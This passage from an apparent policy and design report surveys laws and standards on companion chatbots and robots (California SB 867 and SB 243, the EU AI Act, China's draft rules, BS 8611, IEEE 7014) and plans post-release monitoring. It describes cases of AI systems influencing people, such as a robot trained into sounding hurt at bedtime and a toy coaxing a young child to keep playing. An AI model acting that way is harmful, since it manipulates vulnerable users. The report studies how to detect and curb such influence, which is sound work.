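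The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the American Academy of Pediatrics in California among the supporters of Senate Bill 867 and the California Retailers Association among its opponents. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that the ban only postpones the problem, because lawmakers will be no closer to safety rules when it ends. It adds that careful Californian developers will have to stop while foreign ones carry on.

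The point about postponement is good. Four years would be long enough to agree on tests and study how children respond, but only if somebody pays for that work. However, safeguards have failed for two years, and that record is a poor argument for leaving the toys on sale in the meantime.

Enforcement may also depend on age labels. Many of the Amazon listings that the coalition found promoted toys for children as young as 3 but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. How much such a label would help a seller in California depends on how courts apply the law's definition of a toy.

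### Which rules reach influence that nobody intended?

The ban on toys applies to any toy with a companion chatbot, whatever the maker intended and whatever the toy says. Most other rules either require a company to give people certain information or prohibit particular kinds of influence.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, belongs mainly to the first kind. Operators must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and companies face civil liability for violations (California Family Council, *SB 867*). Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 300*). The law covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it would probably apply to a companion robot but not to one that only announces deliveries. Since November 2025, New York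 has required AI companions to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours in a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. In September 2026, California also passed a package of laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the European Commission proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025, so a team should check the current text. It would be unwise to rely on the exception for obvious cases, because people can see that a robot is a machine but not whether software or a remote human operator is choosing its words.

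Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

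The phrase "or the effect" seems to cover influence that nobody intended, and the Act's introductory recitals add that a provider needn't have intended the harm. But "purposefully" describes the technique, which suggests that unintended influence is excluded. Much depends on that word in the cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Would Article 5 apply? |
|---|---|
| A robot asks which Sean to punch | Almost certainly not. The question weakens a norm but isn't a manipulative technique, and nobody makes a harmful decision because of it. |
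| A robot wrongly says that a man has taken his tablet | Probably not, even though the harm could be severe. An honest error isn't a purposeful technique. Laws on product safety and liability fit better. |
| A companion robot has learned to sound hurt at bedtime | Possibly, if "purposefully" can describe behaviour that training rewarded and no person chose. Lost sleep may not be significant harm. |
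| A toy coaxes a five-year-old to keep playing | More likely, but only if significant harm is likely. |

The toy is a stronger case because Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. That ban also covers "the objective, or the effect", and it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It is therefore the more important of the two bans for a team whose robot will talk to children or to people with dementia. Courts may interpret either ban differently.

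China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft would require companies to remind users that they're talking to AI, watch for signs of emotional dependence and step in when they find them. The duty to watch for dependence would address unintended influence more directly than disclosure does, because it would make the company responsible for noticing an effect on the user. A company releasing a robot in China should check which version of the rules is now in force.

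Two voluntary standards address unintended influence most directly. Under BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, designers should look for "ethical hazards", meaning possible sources of harm to people's psychological well-being or to society. Deception and overreliance count as hazards even if nobody intended them. IEEE 7014, from the engineers' association IEEE, covers systems that imitate empathy, such as a robot that responds to a resident's sad voice. A care home can require either one in its contract with a supplier.

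A robot could therefore follow all the disclosure rules, break no law, and still weaken a norm every day. The team's own limits on influence have to cover such cases.

### After release

Anyone who hears the robot should be able to complain about it, including visitors who have no account or app. A phone number on the robot's side and a named member of staff would be enough. The person who takes the complaint needs the power to switch off the function involved at once, because a robot that offers to fetch a resident's purse shouldn't keep doing so while a committee reviews the complaint.

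People can only complain about influence they notice. For example, few people noticed a chatbot's wording habits even as they adopted them. The team has to look at the robot's conversations to find this kind of influence.

Reading random samples of conversations is a slow way to find rare faults. If the robot implies that it would do something forbidden in one conversation out of 1,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including an example. The team would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. They can find examples faster by having the software save every exchange in which the moral check rejected an order, since a bad implication is most likely there. A small random sample is still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to search for.

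These logs contain what people say in their own homes. Matuszek and colleagues point out that a robot with a hosted model sends each remark to the model's provider, and suggest asking the provider to keep nothing or using a model that avoids this risk. For the team's own copy, a reasonable compromise might be to keep the robot's sentences for a year and the listeners' words for 30 days, and to keep a whole exchange longer only if someone has complained about it or the software has flagged it. The robot's sentences are often enough to find flattery or a loaded label, but a reviewer can't judge a question like "The brown one or the black one?" without knowing what the visitor asked for.

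The team also has to plan for changes it doesn't control. A provider can update a hosted model, retire it or, as FoloToy found, cut off access. The contract should fix the model version and require notice of any change. If the model becomes unavailable, the robot should fall back on templates rather than whichever model is available, because nobody has tested how that model talks to residents. Sending the same 50 remarks to the live system every night would help the team notice unannounced changes.

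For a children's robot, the retest could include a benchmark such as KIDBench, introduced in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026). KIDBench covers ten categories of risky questions and uses a simulated child to ask follow-ups, so it can test whether a model stays within its limits as a conversation continues. Its questions are for ages 7 to 11, so it wouldn't be enough for a toy sold for three-year-olds.

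After any fix, someone other than the maker should repeat the conversation that went wrong. Alilo reviewed its bunny after the 2025 tests, but the review failed, and parents know this only because PIRG tested the toy again a year later.
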